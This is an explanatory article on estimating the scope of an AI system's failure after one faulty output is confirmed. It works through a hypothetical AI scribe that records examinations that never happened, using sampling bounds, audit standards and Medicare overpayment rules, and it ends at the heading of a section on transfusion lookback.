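# Estimating how far an AI failure extends after the first bad output is found

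## What one confirmed bad output does and does not tell you

An organization that confirms a wrong or harmful output from one of its AI systems usually has to find out how far the failure extends. An AI system produces thousands or millions of outputs from the same model, instructions and data, so whatever caused one bad output has probably had the chance to cause others. Some of those may already be in a patient's record or a court filing. Auditors, blood services, manufacturers, medical laboratories and election officials have faced similar problems for decades, and most of the methods that suit AI outputs come from them.

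The investigator must answer three questions: how many past outputs are faulty, which ones they are, and when the system began producing them. Each question needs different evidence, though people tend to treat them as one. An investigator can estimate the total well without knowing whom to notify. Counting the cases on a list of known failures does not give the total either, because nobody knows how many are missing from it. An organization can have both the total and the list for last month without knowing whether the problem began last month or last year.

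### An example, and the terms it needs

In a hypothetical case, a group of clinics uses an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. From January to October, the scribe drafted notes for 12,000 telephone consultations. In November, a patient reads her record and complains that it describes a physical examination of her rash, although the doctor only spoke to her by telephone. The clinics compare the note with the transcript and agree with her.

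The fault in these hypothetical clinics also occurs in real products. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, and two of the three wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls. In one case, the note described the rash even though the clinician had said aloud that an examination would normally come next but was impossible.

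The patient's note is the *index output*, the first output that the clinics confirm as faulty, which starts the investigation. Before looking for others, the clinics need a *fault definition*, a written rule that reviewers use to decide whether a note counts as faulty. One such rule is "The note records an examination that the transcript shows did not happen." A broader rule, "The note contains any statement that the transcript does not support," will produce a larger count from the same notes.

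The rule for what counts as a failure can matter more than anything else in the investigation. Fox and colleagues had AI models review a list of candidate errors, changing only the instruction while keeping the model and the evidence the same. A strict instruction confirmed 9.3% of the candidates and a lenient one 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed failure. The strict standard is not obviously the right one, since a physician who looked at nine candidates it had rejected judged all nine to be genuine failures. A failure rate, the share of outputs that are faulty, is therefore hard to interpret without a written definition of failure, and an organization that changes the rule partway through a review cannot combine the results from before and after the change.

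The *population* is every past output the clinics must reach a conclusion about, here all 12,000 telephone notes. The *frame* is the list from which reviewers can draw outputs to check. If the clinics delete transcripts after six months, by November reviewers can check only the 7,000 most recent notes. The other 5,000 are in the population but not in the frame. A *lot* is a group of outputs made under the same conditions and so exposed to the same causes of failure. If the vendor updated the scribe in June, the notes from before and after the update belong to different lots, and a fault introduced by the update would not affect the earlier lot.

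The clinics can now check notes in several ways. A *census* covers every note in the frame, so it shows how many are faulty and which patients they belong to, but at five minutes a note it takes nearly 600 hours. A *targeted search* covers the notes most likely to share the fault, such as telephone notes containing the words "on examination". It finds cases quickly, but it doesn't measure the failure rate anywhere else, and it misses notes that describe an imaginary examination in other words. A *random sample* gives every note in the frame the same chance of selection, and it can estimate the number of faulty notes in much less time than a census. If 12 of 300 randomly chosen notes are faulty, the rate is around 4%, or about 280 notes in the frame. The clinics would then have identified 12 of the affected patients and have about 268 still to find.

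### Why it matters how the index output came to light

Suppose a reviewer had found the faulty note by drawing one telephone note at random, rather than through a patient's complaint. The chance of drawing a faulty note equals the failure rate, so if that rate were below 5%, the reviewer would have drawn a faulty note less than one time in twenty. A single random draw that turns out faulty therefore puts the failure rate above 5% at 95% confidence.

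A complaint about the same note supports no such inference, because the patient complained because the note was wrong, not because she had picked it at random. The number of complaints is, on average, the number of faulty notes multiplied by the share that patients report, and one complaint is not enough to separate the two. If 60 of the 12,000 notes (0.5%) are faulty and patients report one fault in 20, the clinics receive three complaints on average. They also receive three on average if 3,000 notes (25%) are faulty and patients report one fault in 1,000.

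When the reporting rate is known, a complaint becomes usable evidence. Say that users report one bad output in 500, each independently of the rest. Then 500 bad outputs produce one report on average, and one report points to about 500 bad outputs. To get a range, ask which totals would make a single report surprising. With fewer than 13 bad outputs, the chance of receiving any report at all falls below 2.5%. With more than about 2,800, the chance of receiving no more than one falls below 2.5%. The 95% range therefore runs from roughly 13 to 2,800, or from 0.1% to 23% of the clinics' telephone notes. (This takes the period as fixed in advance. If the clinics count only up to the very first report, and reports arrive instantly, the upper end drops to about 1,840. Complaints lag, so the wider range is the safer one.)

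That range already spans a factor of more than 200, and it assumes the reporting rate is known. If the true rate is one in 5,000, the estimate becomes 5,000 bad outputs, with a range of about 130 to 28,000. Organizations seldom have a measured rate for fault reports. They usually have only the rate at which users press feedback buttons, which is low. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of use of a coding assistant inside Google and found ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Those ratings include approval as well as disapproval, and the reporting rate for faulty answers could be higher or lower. An automated analysis of the developers' own messages classed about 7% of turns as negative, more than ten times the share that received any rating, but this too captures only what users noticed. Developers don't complain about a plausible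 answer when they miss a subtle error in it, so the reporting rate for such errors may be close to zero.

User ratings can also bias the set of conversations an investigator samples from. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, includes an analysis of conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, about 43,000 of them in October 2024 alone. These users are self-selected, and the study warns against comparing absolute rates in this material with rates in general traffic. Anthropic also keeps rated conversations longer than others, so an investigator who looks far enough back may find only rated conversations left to check. Even a random sample of those would include only conversations that users chose to rate.

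A complaint can also distort the search that follows it. Drug safety specialists call this surveillance bias. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes how doctors who watch one group of patients more closely detect more adverse events in it, whether or not more occur. If the clinics responded to the complaint by rereading all the notes of the doctor concerned, they would probably find more faults there than in other doctors' notes, partly because they had checked those notes more closely.

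### How AI failures come to light

Whether this matters in practice depends on how organizations learn of bad outputs. If automatic monitoring caught most of them, the index output would at least come from a detection method whose coverage the organization could test. The available studies give very different figures for the share caught by monitoring, largely because they count different incidents.

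Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press and other reports. The deploying organization's own monitoring had detected 24 of them, or 5.0%. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits. As Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, 5% is surely too low an estimate for all AI failures, because problems that companies catch early and fix quietly never reach the database.

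Companies' internal records correct for that, and they show monitors catching a much larger share of failures. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analyzes all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models. Automatic systems detected about 74% of them. But 115 of the 156 appeared as HTTP 500 errors, the code a server sends when it fails to answer, so they were easy to detect. The clinics' scribe gave no such signal, because it returned a complete and well-formed note.

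An earlier Microsoft study, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), is more relevant to wrong content. It covered June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in the company's other cloud services. Of the severe incidents studied closely, 14.5% involved "invalid inference", where the service returns a bad result without an error. Users often identified and reported these. Monitoring may have improved since, as nearly half of the generative AI services in the study were still in development or preview.

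A monitor that tracks error codes and response times can miss a wrong output. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe a bug they found while testing software that passes requests to AI models. Two requests in the same conversation arrived at the same time. Each read the conversation history, added its own turn and wrote the history back, and the later write erased the earlier turn. From then on, the model answered from an incomplete history. Every request returned a success code, and measures of speed, errors and server health did not change. Pandey and Singh noticed the bug only because a separate test of the content showed the model losing track of its assigned persona.

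The most direct figure for the share of silent incidents, meaning those no alert caught, comes from *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), which counts 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents, or 53%, as silent. The figure deserves some caution because the set is small, Bajaj labelled it herself, and it includes five failures of evaluation systems that count as silent by definition. Without those five, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. None of the four infrastructure failures in the set was silent, which fits the Microsoft findings.

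A silent failure can last for weeks before anyone notices it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant built from AI agents, which had 4,286 automated tests. All 22 were silent because Wu selected only silent failures. A person reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of them, after between 13 hours and 60 days. In one case, error messages leaked into the material a model was summarizing, and the model turned them into a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The system delivered the analysis as a routine digest.

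In a wrong-content failure, the first bad output found will probably be one that someone happened to notice, after an unknown delay, and reported through a channel with an unknown reporting rate. That output proves that the fault exists, but the investigator needs a fresh random sample to estimate the failure rate.

### What a clean sample establishes

Often the random sample contains no faults. The usual textbook interval for a percentage is then useless, because its width depends on the variation within the sample. A sample without errors has no variation, so the formula gives 0% plus or minus 0% whether the sample has ten outputs or ten thousand. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a chapter from the US National Academies, describes how auditors ran into this problem in the 1950s, since most entries in most ledgers are correct and a sample of them may contain no errors.

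The way out is to ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean sample became implausible. Call the failure rate p. A randomly drawn output is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the smaller this probability. Find the rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

That p is the *upper bound* at 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with the sample. At any higher rate, a clean sample of this size would occur less than one time in twenty. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect, and they warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless. Ten clean outputs are compatible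 with a failure rate of up to 26%, thirty with up to 9.5%, and a hundred with up to 3%.

The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the equation reduces to np = 3. The approximation is slightly high and works well for more than about 30 outputs.

The formula can be rearranged to show that the number of clean outputs, n, needed to reach a chosen bound, p, is at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For a bound of 1% this gives 298.1, so the clinics need 299 clean notes. With 298 they would fall just short, since a population with a failure rate of exactly 1% would yield 298 clean draws 5.004% of the time. For a bound of 0.1% they need 2,995. These figures use 95% confidence, but other levels can be chosen. Carter and Woolson use 90% in their example, where seven patients without hearing loss are enough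 to put a treatment's rate of hearing loss below the 31% expected from the standard drug. At 90% confidence the clinics would need 230 clean notes for the 1% bound, and at 99% they would need 459.

Accounting data show how little a modest error-free sample proves. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports a median error rate of 2.4% across 55 sets of accounts receivable (money that customers owe a firm), though researchers had picked those sets because they contained many errors. A random sample of 100 entries would contain no errors about 9% of the time at that rate, and about two-thirds of the time at the lower-quartile rate of 0.4%.

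The formula also applies to the start date. Suppose the clinics know that the fault affects about 4% of notes once it is present, and they want to show that it had not yet begun in May. Ten clean notes from May are weak evidence, because ten notes would all be clean 66% of the time even if the fault were present. The clinics need 74 clean notes. But a single faulty note from May would show that the fault began in May or earlier.

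### Small populations, large populations

The formula treats each draw as independent of the last, as if the reviewer put every checked note back in the pile. Real reviewers do not check the same note twice. Each clean note that they set aside leaves the faulty ones as a larger share of what remains, so the next draw is a little more likely to hit a fault. A run of clean draws is then stronger evidence than the formula allows. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If D of N outputs are faulty, the chance that n draws are all clean is

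(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1).

If 2 of 20 outputs are faulty and you check 10, the chance of missing both is 24%, whereas the simpler formula gives 35%. The upper bound is the largest number of faulty outputs, D, compatible with the sample, meaning the largest D for which the chance of missing them all is still above 5%.

The correction matters little unless the sample is a large part of the population. This table gives the number of clean outputs needed to show with 95% confidence that less than 1% of a population is faulty.

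| Outputs in the population | Clean outputs needed | 1% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 1 |
| 500 | 225 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 258 | 10 |
| 12,000 | 295 | 120 |
| 100,000 | 298 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | 10,000 |

The required sample grows by only 41 when the population grows from 1,000 outputs to a million, because the chance that a random draw is faulty depends on the share of faulty outputs, which is 1% in both cases. In the right-hand column, that 1% is fewer than 10 bad outputs in a population of 1,000 and nearly 10,000 in a population of a million, and each of them may have affected somebody. A company with a million outputs that reports a failure rate "below 1%" after 299 clean checks could therefore still have thousands of bad outputs.

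If the number of people affected is what matters, the investigator should set the bound as a count, and the sample then has to grow with the population. Showing that fewer than ten of the clinics' 12,000 notes are faulty takes 3,106 clean notes, and showing the same for a million notes takes about 259,000. Ruling out a single further faulty output at 95% confidence means checking 95% of the population, whatever its size, so an organization that needs to promise that no other patient is affected must in effect check every output. *Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report that they had none, one can be far more confident that there were none than if only 10% do.

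### What the bound takes for granted

All these figures rest on three assumptions, any of which could be false: the reviewers drew the outputs at random, the sampling frame contains the whole population, and the reviewers recognize every fault they see.

If the sample is not random, the bound covers only outputs like those the reviewers picked. Staff who pull the notes that are quickest to open, or closest in date to the complaint, can check 299 of them and learn nothing reliable about the rest. The index output does not belong in the sample either, because it was found through a complaint. The investigator counts it separately as a known fault.

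If the sampling frame is incomplete, every output missing from it could be faulty without affecting the sample. A clean sample of 299 notes from the clinics' 7,000 checkable ones suggests that fewer than 70 of those 7,000 are faulty, but all 5,000 notes whose transcripts are gone could still be faulty.

If the reviewers miss faults, the true bound is higher than the calculated one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence of harm from treatments, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever no events are found. If reviewers overlook one fault in five at random, the clinics' bound rises from 1% to 1.25%. If they never recognize a certain kind of fault, no number of clean notes puts a limit on how common it is.

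The clinics must also fix the sample size before they start, because stopping whenever the results look good weakens the guarantee. Even when the overall error rate is low, the rate at one clinic can be much higher. If one clinic wrote 100 of the 12,000 notes and all of them are faulty, the overall rate can still be under 1%, and a random sample of 299 notes will include none from that clinic about 8% of the time.

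## Financial and Medicare audits: what follows when a sample contains an error

The clinics' sample of 299 notes puts the failure rate below 1% only if all 299 are clean. If one is faulty, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, or roughly 110 of the 7,000 notes in the frame. The clinics then have to decide whether to call the fault a fluke, look for its cause, check more notes or report the higher figure. Financial auditors face this decision often and have written rules for it. Under Medicare, the US public insurance program for older and disabled people, a hospital or doctor that finds one overpayment may be legally required to look for others with the same cause and repay those too.

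### An attribute sample, step by step

Auditors use *attribute sampling* for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a manager approved each payment before it went out. A payment without that approval is a *deviation*, which corresponds to a faulty AI output. The method estimates how often deviations occur but not how much money they involve.

The auditor first sets a *tolerable rate*, the highest deviation rate at which the approval procedure would still be reliable enough. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of US listed companies, gives examples of 5% or less when the auditor relies heavily on the sample and 10% or more when there is other evidence. Even 5% may be far too high for clinical notes.

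The *expected rate* is the auditor's forecast of the true rate, based on earlier audits or a small preliminary check. The *risk* the auditor accepts is the chance of passing a population whose true rate equals the tolerable rate. A 5% risk corresponds to 95% confidence.

These three choices determine the sample size. If the true rate is p, the chance that n items contain at most c deviations is

Σ (k = 0 to c) n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

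The auditor sets p to the tolerable rate and takes the smallest n that brings this chance down to the chosen risk. With c = 0, the sum reduces to (1 − p)^n, the formula for a clean sample. For a tolerable rate of 5% and a risk of 5%, the auditor needs 59 items if the plan allows no deviations, 93 if it allows one, and 124 if it allows two.

The expected rate helps the auditor choose among those plans. If the true rate is 1%, the population is well within the 5% limit, but the 59-item plan will still fail about 45% of the time because the sample will include at least one deviation. The 93-item plan will fail 24% of the time. Even so, most firms plan for no deviations. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, a 2023 study of seven large UK firms by the country's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, found two that let their staff plan for one deviation when testing frequent controls. Doing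 so raises the sample from 25 items to 40.

Auditors can evaluate the result by looking up the upper bound in a table. The figures below assume a 5% risk and a large population, and come from an American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) table reprinted by McGraw Hill.

| Items checked | No deviations | 1 deviation | 2 deviations | 3 deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.2% | 12.5% |
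| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.6% |

Suppose the tolerable deviation rate is 3% and the auditor checks 150 items. With no deviations, the upper bound on the population's deviation rate is 2.0%, so the sample passes. One unexpected deviation raises the bound to 3.2%, and the sample no longer passes. The observed rate is still only 0.7%, but that is the best estimate of the population's rate, and the auditor needs to show that the rate is unlikely to exceed 3%.

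The deviation doesn't prove that the true rate is above 3% either, but a decision that depended on the lower bound now needs other support. AS 2315 has a similar example, in which 60 items with no deviations support a tolerable rate of 5%, while two or more deviations do not. The example doesn't cover exactly one deviation. The bound for that case in the AICPA table is 7.7%, and an auditor who still accepts the 5% limit takes a risk of about 19%.

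Auditors often choose a smaller sample because they have other evidence, and an AI team might argue that its monitoring lets it check fewer outputs. The FRC's review found that audit teams often overestimated such evidence and seldom explained why they trusted it. The review's illustration adds 60% confidence from testing controls to 30% from a sample to reach the required 90%. AS 2315 instead offers a model that multiplies the risks, though it warns against treating this as a complete formula. If a 40% risk remains after the controls, the risk from the sample must be 25% to reach 10% overall, so the sample must give 75% confidence. At a tolerable rate of 5%, a sample with no errors must contain 28 items to give 75% confidence, compared with 7 for 30%. Multiplying the risks also assumes that the two checks fail independently, which is doubtful if the monitoring and the reviewers overlook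 the same kind of fault.

### Cause and projection

International Standard on Auditing 530 requires the auditor to investigate the nature and cause of every deviation or misstatement (an error in an amount) and consider what else it might affect. The auditor must also project misstatements from the sample to the population. The current UK edition is the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025). AS 2315 has similar provisions. Neither standard is due to change much. An amendment to one paragraph of AS 2315, on risks unrelated to sampling, takes effect on December 15, 2026. The international standards board, the IAASB (2026), has proposed revising three other standards but not ISA 530.

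The cause of an error can help auditors find others. If several errors share a feature, such as a location, a product line or a period, ISA 530 suggests that the auditor identify every item with that feature and extend the checks to them. If all the clinics' faulty notes came from calls after the June update, the clinics could check every later telephone note and continue sampling the earlier ones. They would first need to check how common the feature is, because if 80% of all notes came after the update, three faulty notes would all come from that period about half the time by chance.

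In the example in AS 2315, an auditor checks every twentieth item, 50 out of 1,000, and finds overstatements of $3,000. Because the sample is one-twentieth of the items, the projected overstatement for all 1,000 is $60,000. Correcting only the $3,000 would leave any errors in the other 950 items in place.

The projected error can depend on whether the auditor scales by the number of items or by their value, and the FRC describes both methods in use. The difference method multiplies the average error per item by the number of items, which gives $60,000 here. The ratio method divides the sample's total error by the sample's value and applies that rate to the value of the whole population. If the 50 items were worth $40,000 and the population $1 million, the error rate would be 7.5% and the projection $75,000. The projections differ because these 50 items happen to be worth less than average.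 Someone investigating an AI failure can likewise measure faults per note or faults per page, and should choose before seeing the results.

A projection also applies only to the part of the population that the auditor sampled. If the clinics sample notes from before and after the update separately, they must project each result to its own period and add the two projections. Under both standards, the auditor adds the actual error in items checked in full to the total without projecting it.

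If an auditor cannot check a sampled item because its documents are missing, and no suitable alternative check exists, ISA 530 requires the auditor to count the item as an error. The clinics could apply this rule by sampling from all 12,000 notes instead of the 7,000 with transcripts. About 42% of the draws would count as errors for lack of a transcript. That is a worst case and a poor estimate of the failure rate, but it prevents missing transcripts from making the system look better than the evidence allows.

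### When an error counts as isolated

Organizations often describe their first known failure as isolated, as the law firm Butler Snow did after false citations appeared in its court filings. Under ISA 530, an error is an *anomaly* if it is "demonstrably not representative" of errors in the population, which is expected only in "extremely rare circumstances". To treat an error as an anomaly, the auditor must do additional work to obtain a high degree of certainty that it does not affect the remaining items. AS 2315 has no exception for anomalies.

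This strictness has a good statistical basis when the sample is random. If only one of the clinics' 7,000 notes were faulty, a random sample of 299 would include it just 4.3% of the time, so finding a fault in the sample is evidence that there are more. An index output from a complaint doesn't support that inference, but it isn't evidence that the fault is isolated either, and anyone who claims it is isolated still has to prove it.

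Three common arguments do not meet the ISA 530 test. The strength of "We have found no others" depends on how many outputs the organization checked and how it chose them. "We have fixed the problem" concerns only future outputs. "The model made a random mistake" suggests that there are other errors, since language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the same process produced every other note. Rerunning the transcript doesn't show that the error was isolated. Even if 20 reruns all produce correct notes, the table's upper bound on the error rate for that transcript is still 14%, and the reruns give no bound for the other transcripts.

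The clinics would have a stronger case if they found a cause outside the scribe's normal operation. Suppose the edit log shows that the doctor pasted the examination into the note from an earlier visit. The clinics could search the logs for other pasted passages, check every note that contained one, and sample the rest to confirm that the scribe itself was not recording examinations that never happened. If these checks found no further errors, they could reasonably leave the note out of the projection. They would still have to add it to the total as a known error, because under ISA 530 an uncorrected anomaly remains part of the best estimate.

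### Whether to enlarge the sample

An organization that finds one deviation in 59 outputs may want to check another 34, since one deviation in 93 would meet the 5% limit. But the 93-item plan assumes that the auditor would check all 93 whatever the first 59 contained. An auditor who extends the sample only after a bad result gives the population a second chance to pass. If the true deviation rate is exactly 5%, the population has a 4.8% chance of passing at 59 items and a further 2.6% chance of passing at 93, so the total risk of passing it is about 7.5%. Extending again to 124 items, with two deviations allowed, raises that risk to 9.3%.

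Official guidance differs on whether auditors should enlarge a sample after finding an error. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), written by the inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development for audits of the department's programs, tells auditors that they need not expand testing when they find exceptions. They must investigate the cause and report every exception. If an exception seems too minor to report, they may do more work to gauge its magnitude. ISA 530 lists a larger sample among the possible responses when the first has not given a reasonable basis for a conclusion.

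Much of the disagreement arises because the auditors have different questions to answer. A HUD auditor is testing whether a program complied with a requirement, and a single exception is enough to indicate that it did not. An auditor working under ISA 530 who finds an error still has to reach a conclusion about the whole population. An AI investigator usually has to do the same, so more checking is worthwhile when the first sample leaves too wide a range. The investigator should report the enlarged sample as a better estimate, not as a second attempt to pass, and should use a method that accounts for having already examined the first sample, as election auditors do.

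### Sampling by value, or by possible harm

In an attribute sample, a $50 invoice has the same chance of selection as a $50,000 one. *Monetary-unit sampling* treats each dollar as an item. The auditor selects dollars and examines the invoice that contains each one, so larger invoices are more likely to be selected. In this example, the auditor takes every 10,000th dollar from a random starting point.

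| Invoice | Amount | Running total | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12,000 | $12,000 | Certain |
| B | $3,000 | $15,000 | 30% |
| C | $500 | $15,500 | 5% |
| D | $6,500 | $22,000 | 65% |
| E | $1,000 | $23,000 | 10% |
| F | $7,000 | $30,000 | 70% |

If the starting point is dollar 4,200, the auditor also selects dollars 14,200 and 24,200, which fall in invoices A, B and F. Suppose invoice B was recorded at $3,000 but should have been $2,400, an overstatement of 20%. Invoice B represents $10,000 of the ledger, so the projected overstatement is 20% of $10,000, or $2,000. An error in invoice A would count only at its actual amount, because any invoice of $10,000 or more is certain to be selected and so represents only itself.

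Three selections are too few for a useful bound, but the same formula as before gives the number needed. The FRC tested all seven firms' tools on a population worth £31.5 million, with a limit of £1.2 million on misstatement and no other evidence. The tools gave sample sizes of 71 to 79 items. The rule of three gives 79, since £1.2 million is 3.8% of the total.

For AI outputs, an investigator can replace the money with a weight for possible harm. Suppose 350 of the clinics' 7,000 checkable notes led directly to a prescription, and the clinics give each of those a weight of 20 and every other note a weight of 1, for a total of 13,650. A sample of 300 drawn by weight would contain about 154 prescription notes, compared with about 15 in a simple random sample. If all 300 were clean, the upper bound on the faulty notes' combined weight would be about 1% of the total, or 136 units, which allows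 at most six faulty prescription notes. A clean simple random sample of the same size would allow nearly 70 faulty notes, all of which could be prescription notes.

The drawback is weaker evidence about the ordinary notes, of which as many as 136 could still be faulty. The investigator also has to correct for the weighting when counting faults, because each faulty prescription note in the sample represents about 2.3 notes in the frame, and each faulty ordinary note about 45.

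Weighted sampling can also miss omissions. Value-weighted selection suits auditors looking for overstated amounts, because an understated invoice is less likely to be selected than it would be at its true value, and an unrecorded invoice can't be selected at all. Similarly, a note that leaves out a patient's chest pain may look routine and get a weight of 1. The clinics should therefore set the weights before anyone reviews the sample, using something other than the note, such as the reason for the call or the transcript.

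### Medicare's rule on related overpayments

Medicare pays hospitals and doctors claim by claim, and one wrong billing code can affect thousands of claims. The Social Security Act requires providers to report and return an overpayment within 60 days of identifying it, or by the due date of any corresponding cost report if that is later. *Medicare Program; Reporting and Returning of Overpayments* (2016), a rule from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, set out how hospitals and doctors must meet that duty.

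The eCFR's *Reporting and Returning of Overpayments*, the government's online text as of August 2026, gives the rule in force, section 401.305 of title 42 of the federal regulations. Under a December 2024 amendment, if a provider that has identified one overpayment is conducting a timely, good-faith investigation into whether others arose "from the same or similar cause or reason", the 60-day deadline stops running for all of them. It resumes when the provider has finished investigating and calculated the total, or 180 days after it identified the first overpayment, whichever comes first.

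The text defines identifying an overpayment as knowingly receiving or keeping one. "Knowingly" has the same meaning as in the False Claims Act, where it covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as well as actual knowledge. This definition gives providers a reason to search for other overpayments, although the text does not directly order them to. A billing manager who learns that the software has been adding a wrong code and decides not to check other claims would probably have trouble denying reckless disregard. Keeping the money past the deadline can lead to liability under the False Claims Act.

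Older guidance often describes a different test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments* (2023), a provider also counted as having identified an overpayment if it should have done so through "reasonable diligence". The law firm Holtzman Vogel's summary, *CMS's Revised Medicare Overpayment Rule*, concludes that ordinary negligence can no longer trigger the duty to repay.

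The rule also limits the duty to return overpayments to those the provider identifies within six years of receiving the money. PYA's *Mitigating Risk While Auditing for Revenue Integrity* (2026), from a consultancy that advises healthcare providers, suggests examining the period from when the activity behind the error began, or from six years back, until the activity stopped. An AI organization could set a similar cut-off for practical reasons, but it would not show when the fault began.

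Providers may estimate the total from a sample, but they must then describe their "statistically valid sampling and extrapolation methodology" in the report to Medicare. (Medicare usually calls projection *extrapolation*.) Many providers would find it difficult to check every claim, because the suspension lasts at most 180 days and there can be up to six years of claims.

### Claims samples and the 5% trigger

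Many providers begin with a *probe audit*, which PYA (2026) describes as a targeted, non-statistical review to learn whether a problem is isolated or systemic. PYA suggests reviewing 30 to 50 items, then moving to a random sample if the error rate is high and consistent. It notes that Medicare's manual used to define a high rate as 50%, but it prefers a threshold between 70% and 90%. Such a threshold may help providers decide whether a large repayment calculation is worthwhile. It would be a bad test of whether an AI fault is isolated, because a fault in 10% of clinical notes would fall far below it. Because a probe is targeted, it also doesn't measure the error rate elsewhere.

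The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) uses random samples and, in some cases, a much lower trigger. Providers that settle fraud cases often sign a corporate integrity agreement, under which an independent reviewer checks their claims. In 2001, HHS OIG's *Summary of New CIA Claims Review Procedures* introduced a first sample of 50 paid claims. If the net overpayment was at least 5% of the total paid for those claims, the provider had to do further work.

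HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs*, updated in September 2025, explain that some older agreements still use a 5% threshold. If the error rate in the first sample is 5% or higher, the reviewer draws a full sample, large enough to estimate the total overpayment with the precision set in the agreement, and traces how the errors arose. More recent agreements use one sample of 100 claims and have no threshold. The provider repays the overpayments found in the sample, and the reviewer extrapolates them to the population. The provider then decides whether the overpayment rule requires it to sample further or repay the extrapolated amount. Small practices often have 30 claims reviewed every quarter instead.

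A threshold applied to a sample of 50 claims misses many providers with high error rates. If all claims are the same size and every error is a full overpayment, three errors would trigger the full sample and two would not. A provider with a true error rate of 5% would then avoid the full sample 54% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% would avoid it 11% of the time. By the AICPA table, two errors in 50 are compatible with a rate of up to 12.1%. An organization that uses this kind of trigger for AI outputs should apply it to the upper bound on the error rate, because the observed rate in a small sample can be far below the true rate.

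The older calculation also lets underpayments cancel overpayments. This makes sense for money owed between a provider and Medicare, but not for harm to different people. A note that understates one patient's dose doesn't make up for one that overstates another's. The inspector general's treatment of missing records applies better to AI failures. If the provider cannot produce the documents for a sampled claim, the whole payment counts as an overpayment, and the reviewer may not draw a replacement claim.

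HHS OIG also has reviewers trace each overpaid claim back through the billing process. They check whether someone assigned the right code, whether staff entered it correctly, and whether the software then changed it. The clinics could trace a faulty note the same way, through the recording, the transcript, the scribe's draft and the doctor's edits. If the transcript is accurate and the draft already contains the examination, the scribe caused the error, and the related outputs are the notes it drafted under the same conditions.

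### The dispute over extrapolation

Providers often object when a government auditor extrapolates from a few errors to a large repayment. Home Health Line, a trade publication, describes an HHS OIG audit of the home-care provider VNS Health, released in March 2026. In 100 claims worth $278,147, the auditors found $12,606 in overpayments. From this they estimated that VNS owed nearly $3 million out of $191 million in total payments. VNS rejected all the recommendations, though it agreed to repay part of the $12,606.

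A common objection is that small samples give imprecise estimates. StoneTurn's *Statistical Sampling to Rebut Sampling-Based UPIC Audits* argues that wide margins of error call for skepticism, especially when contractors use the estimates to demand large repayments. StoneTurn is a consultancy with an interest in such disputes, but the point is correct. The usual reply is that the government can claim the low end of the range. HHS OIG audits normally use the lower limit of a 90% confidence interval, which should fall below the true total about 95% of the time. This is probably why the VNS figure is so low, since applying the sample's 4.5% error rate to $191 million would give $8.7 million. Imprecision then favors the provider, because a wider interval reduces the lower limit. This protection doesn't apply under integrity agreements, which have providers repay any extrapolated amount at the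 point estimate, which can be too high.

StoneTurn also warns that a sample with too many expensive claims may overstate the total. That is true if the auditor projects the result as though every claim had the same chance of selection. Monetary-unit sampling gives expensive items a higher chance of selection and corrects for this in the calculation, so the provider needs to show that the auditor did not make that correction.

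No calculation can answer the objection that the auditor measured the wrong thing. StoneTurn gives the example of an audit meant to find upcoding (billing for a costlier service than the patient received) that checks only for missing signatures. Extrapolation magnifies the effect of such disagreements. In the VNS sample, each dollar reviewed represented about $687 in the population, so in a straight projection a dispute over one $1,000 claim would move the total by nearly $700,000. When the clinics check 300 of 7,000 notes, each note represents about 23, and a few borderline judgments can change the estimate noticeably. Having a second reviewer check the borderline notes may improve the result more than a larger sample would.

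Extrapolation works for Medicare partly because a provider can repay $3 million without anyone knowing which of the unchecked claims were wrong. The clinics cannot correct an estimated 280 patient records this way, because someone has to find each record first.

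## Transfusion lookback: tracing from an infected donor to past recipients

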